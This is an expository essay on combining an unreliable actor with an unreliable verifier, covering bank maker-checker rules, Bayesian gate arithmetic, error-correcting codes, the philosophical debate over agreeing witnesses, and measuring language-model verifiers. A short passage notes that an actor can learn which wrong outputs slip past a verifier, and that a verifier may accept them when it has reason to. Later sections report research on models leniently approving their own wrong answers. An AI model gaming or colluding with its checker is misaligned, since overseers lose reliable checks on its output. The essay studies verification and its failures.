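# Getting trustworthy output from an actor and a verifier when neither can be trusted alone

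## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

In banking, maker-checker approval is the rule that no employee can send a payment alone. One person, the maker, enters the payment, and a colleague, the checker, reviews it and approves or refuses it. Kayhan (2024) explains in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, a Citi advice page for business customers, that the rule is needed because everyone eventually makes a mistake, however clever or well trained. The checker makes mistakes too, so the bank relies on the two seldom making the same mistake about the same payment.

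Many other arrangements have this shape. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how unreliable problem-solvers combine, lists provers with proof checkers, programmers with test suites, and laboratories with the groups that replicate their results. In each case, an actor produces an answer or proposes an action, and a verifier examines it and accepts or rejects it. A rejection that stops the output is a veto. The claim is that output the verifier accepts can deserve trust even though neither the actor nor the verifier deserves it alone.

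The claim is false without conditions, and Citi's own experience provides a counterexample. In April 2024, three months after that advice appeared, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that two employees missed the error and a third caught it 90 minutes after the entry had posted. The second employee's job was to check the entry, as Estrada notes in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (2025). No money left the bank, and Citigroup said that other controls would have stopped it from leaving. One incident doesn't establish a failure rate. Major banks process millions of transactions a day, and Citigroup had ten near misses of a billion dollars or more that year, down from 13 the year before. Still, the presence of a checker is poor evidence that a payment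 is right.

### Three ways to be untrustworthy

An actor or verifier can be untrustworthy in three ways, which call for different remedies. It may be wrong often, with a measured error rate that is too high. Its reliability may be unknown, because nobody has measured its error rate or because somebody measured it on a different kind of work. Or it could be deceptive, meaning that it might produce or approve bad output on purpose and hide the fact.

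Kayhan's case for dual approval doesn't separate ordinary mistakes from deceptions. A typing error in an account number is an ordinary mistake, and theft by an employee is a deception. A clerk fooled by a scammer is harder to classify, because the clerk is honest but the scammer caused the error deliberately and will have chosen a request that looks plausible to the checker too. The Bank for International Settlements also warns, in its guidance on operational risk, that giving one person or team conflicting duties without dual controls or some other countermeasure may lead to hidden losses and errors.

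*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 reference paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, draws similar distinctions for computer engineering. It separates malicious faults from nonmalicious ones and divides the nonmalicious human faults into accidents and incompetence. Its list of faults rightly omits unknown reliability, which is a gap in what the user knows and may involve no defect in the part. Unknown reliability matters instead for dependability, which the paper defines as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted". An actor that is right 99% of the time does not meet this definition if nobody is in a position to know that it is.

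The arithmetic below applies to an actor or verifier that is often wrong, but at a known and steady rate. If its reliability is unknown, the arithmetic is missing inputs. Deception is worse, because a deceptive actor or verifier can change its error rate after someone has measured it.

### What counts as trustworthy output

Released output is what the actor produced and the verifier accepted. Released accuracy is the share of it that is correct, and output is trustworthy when its released accuracy exceeds the standard required for its use. This follows Avižienis and colleagues' other definition of a dependable system, as one that avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". No single standard suits every use, since one wrong item in twenty may be fine for a list of suggested reading but intolerable for payments.

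Their definition covers severity as well as frequency, but released accuracy measures only frequency. It counts a payment that is off by five dollars and one that is off by $81 trillion as one error each. When errors differ that much in size, the standard has to apply to the large ones separately. Firms already do something like this when they follow Kayhan's suggestion and require a second approval only for certain types or values of transaction.

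Coverage is the share of cases in which the pair releases any output. Aksu separates it from accuracy because a system can raise its accuracy by declining the hard cases. A verifier that let through one trivial output a year could have a perfect record and be useless. How much lost coverage a user can tolerate depends on whether there is a safe state, a condition the system can fall back to without harm when nothing is released. Most payments have one, since the money can stay where it is until someone reviews the case, but a pair steering a vehicle at speed may not have one.

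### The gate formula

Three numbers describe an actor-verifier pair that makes one attempt at each case. The actor's accuracy is p. The true-accept rate, t, is how often the verifier accepts a correct output, and the false-accept rate, f, is how often it accepts a wrong one.

An output is correct and accepted with probability p × t. It is wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × f. To get the chance that an accepted output is correct, Bayes' rule divides the first of these products by their sum, which is the overall chance of acceptance:

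released accuracy = p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

The sum in the denominator is also the coverage. The expression becomes easier to read in odds, the chance of being correct divided by the chance of being wrong, because the common denominator then cancels:

odds after acceptance = p ÷ (1 − p) × t ÷ f

So acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by the likelihood ratio, t ÷ f. Aksu calls this the verification odds law. It is Bayes' rule applied to a gate, and it holds regardless of what the actor and verifier are made of.

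Suppose an actor is right 70% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, 70 are correct, and the verifier accepts 63 of those. It also accepts 3 of the 30 wrong ones. The pair therefore releases 66 outputs, about 95% of which are correct, compared with 70% for the actor alone. Acceptance by the verifier has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90% divided by 10%), so it raises the odds that an output is correct from 7:3 to 21:1. The pair withholds the other 34 outputs, of which 27 are wrong and 7 are correct.

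The 34 cases without an accepted answer also matter. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper on how to divide computing effort between producing answers and checking them, counts such cases as failures. Success is then the chance that an answer is accepted times the accuracy of accepted answers. For the pair above, that is 66% times 95.5%, or 63%. The actor alone scored 70%, so by this measure adding the verifier made things worse. The measure is important for anyone who needs an answer every time.

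Whether the trade is a good one depends on how much worse a wrong release is than a withheld case. Let a withheld case be a loss of 1 unit, a wrong release a loss of c units and a correct release no loss. Over 100 cases, the actor alone loses 30c, the pair loses 3c + 34, and releasing nothing loses 100. If a wrong release is ten times as bad as a withheld case, the three totals are 300, 64 and 100, so the pair has the lowest loss. Dropping the verifier and releasing everything is better if c is below about 1.26, and releasing nothing is better if c is above 22. Aksu gives the general form, known as Chow's rule, which is to release an output when its probability of being correct exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the loss from withholding to the loss from a wrong release. At c = 20 the rule requires 95%, which this pair just clears. At c = 100 it requires 99%, which the pair does not reach.

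Now change one part at a time.

| Actor right | Verifier accepts correct / wrong | Correct released per 100 | Wrong released per 100 | Withheld per 100 | Released accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% / 10% | 63 | 3 | 34 | 95% |
| 30% | 90% / 10% | 27 | 7 | 66 | 79% |
| 70% | 90% / 90% | 63 | 27 | 10 | 70% |

In the middle row, the verifier is the same, but the actor is right only 30% of the time. The verifier still distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones as well as before, but an output it accepts now has roughly a one in five chance of being wrong, up from less than one in twenty. Anyone who learned to trust the verifier's approval in the first setting would trust it far too much in the second.

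The bottom row pairs the original actor with a verifier that accepts 90% of both correct and wrong outputs. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds do not change. The pair withholds ten outputs, seven correct and three wrong, and the remaining outputs are correct at the same rate as the actor's unfiltered outputs. The useful verifier also accepts 90% of correct outputs, so a developer who tested the two only on correct work could not tell them apart.

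Verification yields a gain only if t exceeds f. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) derives the equivalent condition that the verifier's accuracies on good and bad outputs must sum to more than 1. Aksu points out that if t is below f, swapping the verifier's verdicts gives a likelihood ratio above 1, so a verifier that is reliably wrong is more useful than one that approves at random.

In these examples, then, only a particular pair put to a particular use deserves trust. The 70% actor has not improved, and the usefulness of the verifier's approval is not fixed. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Using 37 models and nine sets of test problems, they had models judge solutions written by themselves or by other models. They measured verifier gain, which is released accuracy minus the actor's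 own accuracy, because the verifier's acceptance rates and the actor's accuracy each describe only one part of the pair. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked a model from another family, so a verifier's usefulness depended on whose work it was checking.

However, verifier gain can be larger even when the final output is worse. In the table, the gain is about 25 points with the strong actor and 49 points with the weak one, but the weak pair still produces worse output. Gain is a sensible guide to whether checking is worth the effort, but the decision to rely on the output has to be based on how good it is after checking.

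Aksu states the formula for parts whose errors are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the output is correct, one part's behaviour gives no further information about the other's. The formula doesn't strictly need this assumption if t and f are measured on this actor's own correct and wrong outputs. Bayes' rule then gives the released accuracy whatever errors the two parts share, because every shared error already counts towards f. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, defines the false-accept rate on the actor's own errors from the start, so correlation leaves the result for a single verifier intact and invalidates only the extrapolation to several in a row. Independence matters for a single verifier when the rates come from somewhere else, such as a test set of other people's mistakes. Most people get their rates this way,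 so the assumption matters in practice.

### Why a pair can detect an error and not correct it

Sailors used to say that a ship should carry one chronometer or three, never two, because when two disagree, the navigator knows that at least one is wrong but not which. The problem is the same, or slightly worse, when a verifier rejects an actor's answer, since a second chronometer at least gives another time, while a bare rejection gives no alternative answer.

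Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, explained the difference between detecting and correcting errors geometrically. He defined the distance between two strings of binary digits as the number of places where they differ. Suppose a code permits only 001, 010, 100 and 111, each two places from every other. Flipping one digit always produces a string outside the list, so the receiver can detect the error. But a receiver who gets 000 cannot correct it, because a single flip could have produced it from 001, 010 or 100. Correcting one error requires permitted strings at least three places apart, so that the damaged string is still closer to the original than to any other permitted string. In the four-string code, two flips turn one permitted string into another, which passes the check. The counterpart in an actor-verifier pair is the shared error, a wrong output that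 the actor produces and the verifier accepts.

Hamming took up error correction because self-checking computers stopped too often. Bell Telephone Laboratories had built two relay computers for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds, with 8,900 relays between them, and in the early period two or three relays failed each day. Because the machines checked themselves, these failures did not introduce undetected errors, but they often halted computations on nights and weekends, when nobody was there to restart them. Stopping was safe but wasted computing time, so Hamming wanted machines that could fix the error and carry on.

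In the running example, a rejection means that the actor and the verifier disagree. The verifier is at fault in 7 of the 34 rejections, about one in five. With the weaker actor, it is at fault in 3 of 66. Someone who knows these rates can tell which part is more likely to be wrong, but not which one is wrong in a given case. When a question has only two possible answers, releasing the opposite of each rejected answer would be right 27 times in 34, or 79%, well short of the 95% for accepted outputs. A user who needs greater reliability has to get a third opinion, run another attempt, or have a person check the invoice.

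The remedy of a third clock has a well-known precedent in computing. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, von Neumann asked whether a machine built from parts that each fail with some fixed probability can keep its error rate within a chosen limit. One of his constructions runs three copies and takes the majority result. Aksu and Han both trace their work back to him.

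### The premises behind the 95%

The figure for the running example holds only if the actor and verifier together meet four conditions. Any of these can fail with little change in how the pair accepts and rejects output.

The verifier must be more likely to accept a correct output than a wrong one. How much more likely it must be depends on how often the actor is right and how reliable the accepted outputs need to be for their intended use.

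The verifier must also be reliable on the outputs the actor gets wrong. Suppose it accepted 10% of the wrong outputs in a test set but accepts 50% of the wrong outputs this actor produces. The pair then releases 63 correct outputs and 15 wrong ones, so 81% of the released outputs are correct, regardless of the accuracy stated in the specification.

The formula is reliable only if neither the actor nor the verifier games the other. An actor that has learned which wrong outputs get through will produce more of them, and a verifier with a reason to accept them will do so. Rates measured last month may therefore no longer be accurate, and the formula doesn't show whether they have changed.

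Finally, rejections have to be enforced. If staff release half of what the verifier rejects, correct and wrong alike, the pair releases on average 66.5 correct and 16.5 wrong outputs per 100 cases, and accuracy drops to 80%. If they release all of it, accuracy returns to 70% and the verifier only adds delay.

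## How much each part must know on its own

The gate formula requires a verifier that accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. People seem to require less of witnesses. When two doubtful witnesses who have never spoken to each other tell the same story, most people believe it and stop caring how doubtful each witness was. People have long reasoned this way. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) cites the rule in Deuteronomy that convicting someone takes at least two or three witnesses. If agreement could make up for any lack of knowledge, a builder could trust whatever an actor and a verifier agreed on, even if neither knew anything.

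### The dispute over doubtful witnesses

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the case its modern form in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). His witnesses are unreliable, and any one report does little to support the story. But there are so many false stories a witness could tell that several witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes Lewis's comparison of such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large lot. Lewis added that no amount of agreement can produce credibility unless each report already has some of its own, however slight.

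Laurence BonJour rejected that condition in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He wrote that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He argued that as long as the witnesses are independent, enough agreement eventually leaves truth-telling as the only explanation, even if all of them are habitual liars. BonJour was defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together and need no foundation outside the system. Witnesses who become credible only by agreeing with each other would be a good model for it.

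### Why worthless reports stay worthless

Michael Huemer turned the dispute into a problem in probability in 1997. Let A be the claim at issue, W1 the event that the first witness asserts it, and W2 the event that the second witness does. P(A | W1) is the probability of A given that the first witness has asserted it. For the two witnesses, the conditional independence that Aksu assumes of an actor and a verifier is:

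P(W2 | W1, A) = P(W2 | A)

P(W2 | W1, not-A) = P(W2 | not-A)

Reports that meet this condition can still be correlated. In Poston's example, a son's report of a leak in the bathroom makes it more likely that a daughter will report one too, because both children are responding to the same leak.

A witness with no individual credibility leaves the probability of the claim where it was:

P(A | W1) = P(A)

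P(A | W2) = P(A)

Suppose that A is neither certain nor impossible. The proof takes four steps.

1. By Bayes' rule, P(A | W1) = P(A) × P(W1 | A) ÷ P(W1). Since the left side equals P(A), P(W1 | A) must equal P(W1).
2. P(W1) is a weighted average of P(W1 | A) and P(W1 | not-A). An average that equals one of its two components equals the other as well, so the first witness asserts A equally often whether it is true or false. Call that rate k1, and call the second witness's rate k2.
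3. By conditional independence, the chance that both witnesses assert A is k1 × k2 if A is true. If A is false, it is also k1 × k2.
4. The likelihood ratio of the two reports together is therefore 1, and P(A | W1, W2) = P(A).

Adding more worthless witnesses changes nothing. Huemer put the proof under the heading "Coherentism refuted". *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) extended the proof to witnesses who report different but related facts, such as one who says that Robert has a gun and another who says that he is a professional criminal.

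The proof is easier to remember in terms of likelihood ratios, which multiply across reports that are conditionally independent. Their product stays at 1 if every ratio is 1 and grows with each report if every ratio is above 1. If there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness is twice as likely to name Smith if he is guilty as if he is innocent, then one witness naming Smith raises the probability that he is guilty from 10% to 18%, five raise it to 78%, and ten raise it to 99%. Lewis was therefore right that each witness needs some credibility, but only a little.

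### What counts as worthless

BonJour's habitual liars are still a counterexample in one sense. But Roche points out in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that what counts as "worthless" depends on how many answers a witness could have given. In Roche's case of ten suspects, someone who picks at random is right 10% of the time, so a witness who is right half the time is far better than chance. If such witnesses spread their wrong answers evenly over the other suspects, one who names Smith raises the probability of his guilt to 50%, and two raise it to 90%. Even if each witness is wrong four times out of five, six who all name Smith make his guilt about 94% probable.

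Roche reads BonJour as holding that a report has no credibility when its claim is 50% likely given the report. On that reading, Lewis and BonJour do not disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is not the standard meaning of lacking credibility. Whichever reading is correct, a builder should judge whether a report is worthless by comparing it with chance on the question at hand, not with 50%.

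If twenty witnesses who point at random all name Smith, the probability that he is guilty stays at 10%. Such witnesses would almost certainly not all pick the same man, but that coincidence is equally unlikely whether Smith is guilty or innocent, so it isn't evidence for either. Three such witnesses, for example, will all name him once in a thousand times in both cases.

If an actor and a verifier have independent errors and only one of them knows anything, the pair knows as much as that one does. The actor can know little, but then the verifier has more to do. For the released output to be 95% accurate (odds of 19 to 1), the verifier needs a likelihood ratio of 19 divided by the actor's odds of being right. That ratio is about 8 for an actor that is right 70% of the time, 44 for one that is right 30% of the time, and 1,881 for one that is right 1% of the time.

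### Huemer's retraction

Huemer later decided that he had refuted too much. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (Huemer, 2011), he argues that a coherentist need not accept conditional independence. Its job was to exclude a second witness who asks the first what he is going to say and then repeats it, and a weaker condition does that job:

P(W2 | W1, not-A) ≤ P(W2 | not-A)

If the claim is false, the first witness's assertion doesn't make the second more likely to assert it. Oddly enough, this is the definition of independence that Lewis himself had used, and the proof against BonJour fails under it. What BonJour's conclusion needs, Huemer shows, is that the second witness is more likely to concur when the claim is true:

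P(W2 | W1, A) > P(W2 | W1, not-A)

Some probability distributions satisfy this condition even though each witness is useless alone. The first pair of columns below shows an example for a claim that starts at 50% probability.

| Who asserts A | First version: A true | First version: A false | Repaired version: A true | Repaired version: A false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
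| Only the first witness | 10% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Only the second witness | 10% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Neither | 40% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

In the first version, each witness asserts A half the time whether or not A is true, so neither report alone changes the probability of A. But when both assert A, the probability rises to 80%. Witnesses would produce this pattern if one of them already knew a good deal about A. Suppose the first witness flips a coin to decide what to say. The second sees the coin and has an opinion about A that is right 80% of the time. He copies the first witness if he thinks A is true and says the opposite if he thinks it is false. This produces exactly the numbers in the table, because whether the two reports match reveals the second witness's opinion.

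The same code makes silence informative, because A is also 80% likely when neither witness asserts it. Huemer calls this negative coherence justification and assumes that no coherentist wants it. His repair is to redefine a lack of credibility. A witness now lacks it if his assertion leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness does not join him:

P(A | W1, not-W2) = P(A | W2, not-W1) = P(A)

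The last two columns satisfy this. Two assertions raise the probability of A to 80%, one leaves it at 50%, and none lowers it to 29%, which is how sensible witnesses ought to behave. But the first witness's assertion raises the probability to 67% before the second has spoken, because he asserts A 60% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Any numbers that fit the repair will have a similar result. If his assertion raises the probability when the second witness agrees and leaves it unchanged when the second doesn't, it must raise it on average, so the repaired witnesses meet Lewis's condition after all.

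Olsson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, answers Huemer on other grounds. He argues that conditional independence has proved useful across philosophy and computer science, while the substitutes have no comparable record, so Huemer saves coherentism only by disconnecting it from the way people normally apply probability. He adds that a critic could call the defence incomplete, because nobody has shown that agreement must raise the probability under the new conditions. This is easy to show. In the repaired version, the first witness, taken alone, is equally likely to assert A whether A is true or false. If the second witness concurs more often when A is true, then both witnesses assert A more often when it is true.

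The trouble for a builder is that Huemer's inequality describes how two parts behave together. Nobody can read it off from their separate records, and when each part is worthless alone, it amounts to the statement that they agree more often on truths than on falsehoods. Someone has to establish that by testing the pair on cases with known answers. (Huemer, for his part, still finds coherentism implausible and withdraws only the claim that probability theory refutes it.)

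### Unknown reliability is not nil

Agreement is more useful when we don't know whether the parts are any good, which is more common than knowingly pairing two worthless ones. Poston works through a model of Olsson's in which two witnesses are either both perfectly reliable or both answer at random. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that they are reliable. The table shows how likely an answer is to be correct after one, two or three witnesses have given it, for questions with different numbers of equally likely answers.

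| Possible answers | Before any report | One witness | Two agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 59% | 65% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 57% | 93% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 92% | 99.9% |

Agreement helps here because it changes our estimate of how reliable the witnesses are. With ten possible answers, the chance that they are reliable stays at 10% after one report, because a random witness and a reliable one are equally likely to name any given suspect. When the second report matches, the chance rises to 53%. Schubert and Olsson (2013) prove a more general result in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*: if witnesses are either all reliable or all unreliable, more coherence, on one prominent measure, raises the probability that they are reliable.

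However, these numbers depend on the assumed 10%. In *Can we trust our memories?*, Olsson and Shogenji (2004) conclude that Lewis was essentially right to require some initial credibility, but that the strong support he hoped to get from agreement depends on the principle of indifference. This principle gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. People use it when they have no measurements, and an actual pair of parts may not conform to it.

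The model also leaves out the possibility that both witnesses are drawn to the same wrong answer. For the question with 100 possible answers, adding a 5% chance of this and reducing the chance of random answering by the same amount lowers the figure for two agreeing witnesses from 92% to 63%. More witnesses with the same weakness barely help, and no number of them can raise it past 67%, because reliable witnesses and identically mistaken ones are equally likely to agree.

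Poston draws a more hopeful lesson from unknown reliability. Under the usual rules of probability, someone who is certain that a coin is fair can't change their mind after seeing 723 heads in 1,000 tosses, although they obviously should. Poston describes seeing an odd shadow at night, then hearing a toddler say something like "snake", and then hearing a six-year-old say it during play. Each event seemed meaningless by itself, but together they prompted a search, which turned up a snake. On this account, agreement can reveal that reports were relevant all along, and BonJour's intuition survives. Critics reply that an ideal reasoner would have given each report a little weight from the start. Both sides can accept the practical rule of never being certain that a part is worthless. If two dismissed parts keep agreeing on hard cases, that is a good reason to test them, but not yet a reason to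 release what they agree on.

### Why a matching answer is stronger than a yes

The table for witnesses of unknown reliability also shows how much the number of possible answers matters. Two matching answers to a yes-or-no question raised the probability by only nine points, while two matching answers to a question with a hundred possible answers raised it by 91. Schubert and Olsson compare two pairs of witnesses describing a robber. Both witnesses in the first pair describe a red-headed man in his forties in a blue leather jacket and green shoes, while both in the second mention only a man in a blue leather jacket. Each pair agrees completely, but the detailed match is more striking. Duddy (2013) shows in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* that the impossibility proofs no longer apply when testimonies agree on incidental details.

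If two problem-solvers are each right 30% of the time and spread their errors evenly over about 100 wrong answers, they are both right in 9% of cases. They are both wrong in 49% of cases, but they give the same wrong answer in only about one-hundredth of those, or 0.49% of the total. So when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time (9 / 9.49). Two solvers who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions are right only 84% of the time when they agree, because two wrong answers to such a question always match.

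The weak solvers' 95% depends heavily on the even spread. Suppose that half of each solver's errors fall on one tempting wrong answer, such as the result of forgetting to convert miles to kilometres. Each now gives that answer in 35% of cases, so both give it in about 12%. When they agree, they are right about 42% of the time. In general:

accuracy when two solvers agree = chance both are right ÷ (chance both are right + chance both give the same wrong answer)

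A wrong answer doesn't have to be very tempting to make agreement less reliable. Once a single wrong answer attracts more than about 11% of each solver's errors, the solvers are right less than 90% of the time when they agree. As that answer attracts more of their errors, the rate of agreement rises from 9% of cases to 21%, so someone who judged the pair by how often it agreed would think it had improved.

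The problem itself leads both solvers to the same mistake, even if they don't communicate. Roche makes a similar point about the ten suspects. If every witness has a strong motive to accuse Smith in particular, their agreement is no surprise, even if they are lying independently.

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, uses common causes of this sort to attack arguments from agreement in general. A scientist could repeat an experiment with trivial changes, treat the runs as conditionally independent, and raise support for a claim to its upper limit. Hudson calls this absurd and blames conditional independence for ignoring causes of agreement that are unrelated to truth. This is a good reason not to assume conditional independence, but it doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong. A miscalibrated instrument that has given one false reading is more likely to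 give another, so its readings are not conditionally independent.

A claim can also remain improbable after a specific match if it was improbable enough to begin with. Olsson mentions two independent witnesses who both attribute a dog's death to witchcraft. In another pair, one witness reports cancer and the other pneumonia. Although the first pair agree perfectly, witchcraft is still a worse explanation than cancer and pneumonia together.

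### Working blind or inspecting the answer

A builder can therefore choose between two kinds of verifier. A blind verifier works the problem without seeing the actor's answer and accepts only if the two answers match. An inspector checks the actor's answer and accepts or rejects it. The table compares the two for an actor that is right 30% of the time, using the verifier from the running example as the inspector and a second weak solver as the blind verifier.

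| Verifier | Accepts correct / wrong | Correct released per 100 | Wrong released per 100 | Released accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 90% / 10% | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| Blind solver, errors spread evenly | 30% / 0.7% | 9 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Blind solver, half of errors on one tempting answer | 30% / 18% | 9 | 12 | 42% |

When errors are spread evenly, the blind solver is much less able than the inspector, but a much smaller share of the answers it releases are wrong. It also withholds more correct answers, because it can accept one only when it finds that answer itself. If a wrong release is less than about four times as bad as a withheld case, the inspector gives the lower total loss. If it is between about four and 19 times as bad, the blind solver does, and above that it is best to release nothing.

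Blind work also protects against deference. An inspector reads the actor's answer first, often with a fluent argument for it, and may accept it without doing the work. The blind solver would quickly lose its low false-accept rate if it could see the answer too. If it copied the actor's answer in one case out of ten, with errors spread evenly, released accuracy would fall from 95% to 60%, because each copied error looks just like a match.

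Blind work catches errors that arise after the two parts' work separates, but not errors in the material they share. If a second clerk had retyped the amount of Citigroup's $81 trillion credit from the original request, without seeing the first entry, the error would have gone undetected only if that clerk had accidentally typed the same 14-digit figure. A clerk who reviews a completed screen can let the error through simply by overlooking it. But if the request itself is forged, both clerks will type the same forged amount.

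The best argument for inspection is that checking an answer can be far easier than producing it, so a verifier can be much weaker than the actor at the actor's task and still be good enough. Someone who cannot factor 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97 and confirm the result. On that task, a blind verifier that cannot factor would accept nothing, while an inspector that can only multiply would accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one.

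Some answers are harder to check. If the actor reports that 8,053 is prime, the inspector has no factors to multiply, so it has to search for factors itself or ask the actor for a proof. Omissions are also harder to check. An inspector can confirm each problem that an actor lists in a contract, but it has to read the whole contract to find out whether the list is complete.

Inspection is also the only practical choice when a task has many correct answers. Good translators rarely produce identical paragraphs, and good programmers rarely write identical programs, so a blind verifier that required a match would reject nearly everything. It could compare meaning or behaviour instead of wording, but judging whether two different outputs are equivalent requires inspecting them.

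A system's designer can sometimes get part of the benefit of a blind check by asking the verifier for more than a yes. The verifier might have to state the total it calculated, or identify the clause that supports a conclusion, before it sees the actor's total or clause. A careless verifier can easily say yes, but it will almost never match a six-figure total by guessing. If the whole problem has one short answer, the verifier can solve it and record the result before looking at the actor's work, since it can't work blind once it has seen the actor's answer.

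## Measuring the verifier on the actor's own mistakes

A verifier usually comes with a single accuracy figure, the share of its verdicts that were right on some test set. That figure predicts released accuracy poorly because it combines the true-accept and false-accept rates, and because the mistakes in the test set are usually another actor's.

General accuracy can hide large differences between verifiers. Suppose two verifiers are both 90% accurate on a test set in which half the outputs are wrong. One accepts 99% of correct outputs and 19% of wrong ones, and the other accepts 81% and 1%. If the actor is right 70% of the time, 92% of the output the first verifier releases is correct. The second releases less output, but 99.5% of it is correct. General accuracy can even be higher for a useless verifier. If the actor is right 95% of the time, a verifier that approves everything is 95% accurate,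 while the one from the running example is only 90% accurate.

The false-accept rate also has to be measured on the actor's own errors because, as Han notes, they can fool a verifier that is excellent at catching random ones. Published rates often come from other kinds of errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier mistakes, cites a maths-scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2% of wrong answers. Those answers were synthetic, so the 2% may not hold for a real actor's mistakes.

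### How to measure the two rates

The measurement takes five steps.

1. Collect a random sample of the actor's outputs on the work it will really do, with the prompts, tools and settings it will have in operation.
2. Label each output correct or wrong by a method that is more reliable than the verifier and hidden from it, such as a reference answer, the final state of a database or an expert's judgement.
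3. Run the verifier on the whole sample, exactly as it will run in operation.
4. Work out the true-accept rate from the correct outputs and the false-accept rate from the wrong ones.
5. Put an interval around each rate, and calculate released accuracy from the unfavourable ends.

People are most tempted to skip the second step, because the verifier already gives a verdict on everything. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured what happens without independent labels. A small language model solved maths problems, and a larger one checked the solutions and replaced those it rejected. The researchers withheld the reference answers from the system and repeatedly retrained the small model on the corrections, which made it worse. The verifier's estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers stayed near 3% throughout, while the rate measured against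 the reference answers was between 14% and 32%. This was a single training run, and the exact path could differ in another, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Labels also contain errors, and these matter more as the verifier improves. Suppose the labelling method is wrong 2% of the time, the actor is right 70% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones. Some correct outputs will be labelled "wrong", and the verifier will rightly accept most of them, so its false-accept rate will appear to be about 5% instead of 1%. If the labelling method instead misses the same errors as the verifier, those errors count as correct outputs and the verifier looks better than it is.

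Small samples also leave the false-accept rate uncertain. If a verifier accepts 3 of 30 wrong outputs, its measured rate is 10%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 26%. In the running example, released accuracy could then be from 89% to 98%, even if the true-accept rate were known exactly.

When the verifier accepts none of n wrong outputs, the upper limit is the highest false-accept rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record:

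(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the verifier rejects all 30 wrong outputs, the upper 95% bound on its false-accept rate is therefore about 10%. That is just enough to support the 95% released accuracy in the running example. To support 99% with the same actor and true-accept rate, the verifier would need to reject about 141 wrong outputs without accepting any, which means labelling about 470 outputs in total.

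Getting the bound down to 1% takes 300 wrong outputs, and a better actor needs more attempts to produce them. An actor that is wrong 30% of the time needs about 1,000 attempts, while one that is wrong 3% of the time needs about 10,000. The rule also assumes that the wrong outputs are independent. If all 300 come from the same misread instruction, they are weak evidence of how the verifier will handle a different mistake.

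### Verifiers that accept their own mistakes

Many builders use one model as both actor and verifier because it is cheap and convenient. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this arrangement on questions about medical images, using six small open models that take images and text as input. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. That rate alone doesn't show that they are more lenient toward their own answers, since a lenient verifier also accepts other models' wrong answers.

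To separate the two, the researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models across five sets of questions. They had each model judge all of the answers, including its own, in a fresh conversation without knowing which model had written them. This produced 122,364 judgments, and since every answer was wrong, every acceptance was a mistake. Their statistical model allowed for some verifiers being more lenient than others and some actors making more plausible errors.

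They expressed the remaining effect, that of a model judging itself, as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a model accepts its own wrong answer divided by the odds that it accepts a comparable one from another model. All six ratios were above 1, ranging from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. The verifier in the running example accepts 10% of wrong outputs. If that rate was measured on other models' errors, odds ratios in this range would raise its rate on its own errors to between 20% and 49%, and released accuracy would fall from 95% to between 91% and 81%.

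Jin and colleagues ran a second test, with 1,200 answers, half of them correct, to check whether models simply favor their own answers, right or wrong. The preference for a model's own answers was on average 7 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong, but this difference varied widely between models. It was 26 points for Gemma-4-E4B, 14 for Lingshu-7B and 10 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. It was close to zero for Qwen3-VL-8B and for MedGemma, which had the largest odds ratio in the first test, and slightly negative for Phi-4-Multimodal. So some of these models may favor all their own answers, not their errors in particular. That is still bad for the pair. The false-accept rate starts lower, so adding the same number of points to both acceptance rates lowers the likelihood ratio.

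Having the same model answer the question again without seeing its first answer did not solve the problem either. In 79% of the cases where the first answer was known to be wrong, the model repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it.

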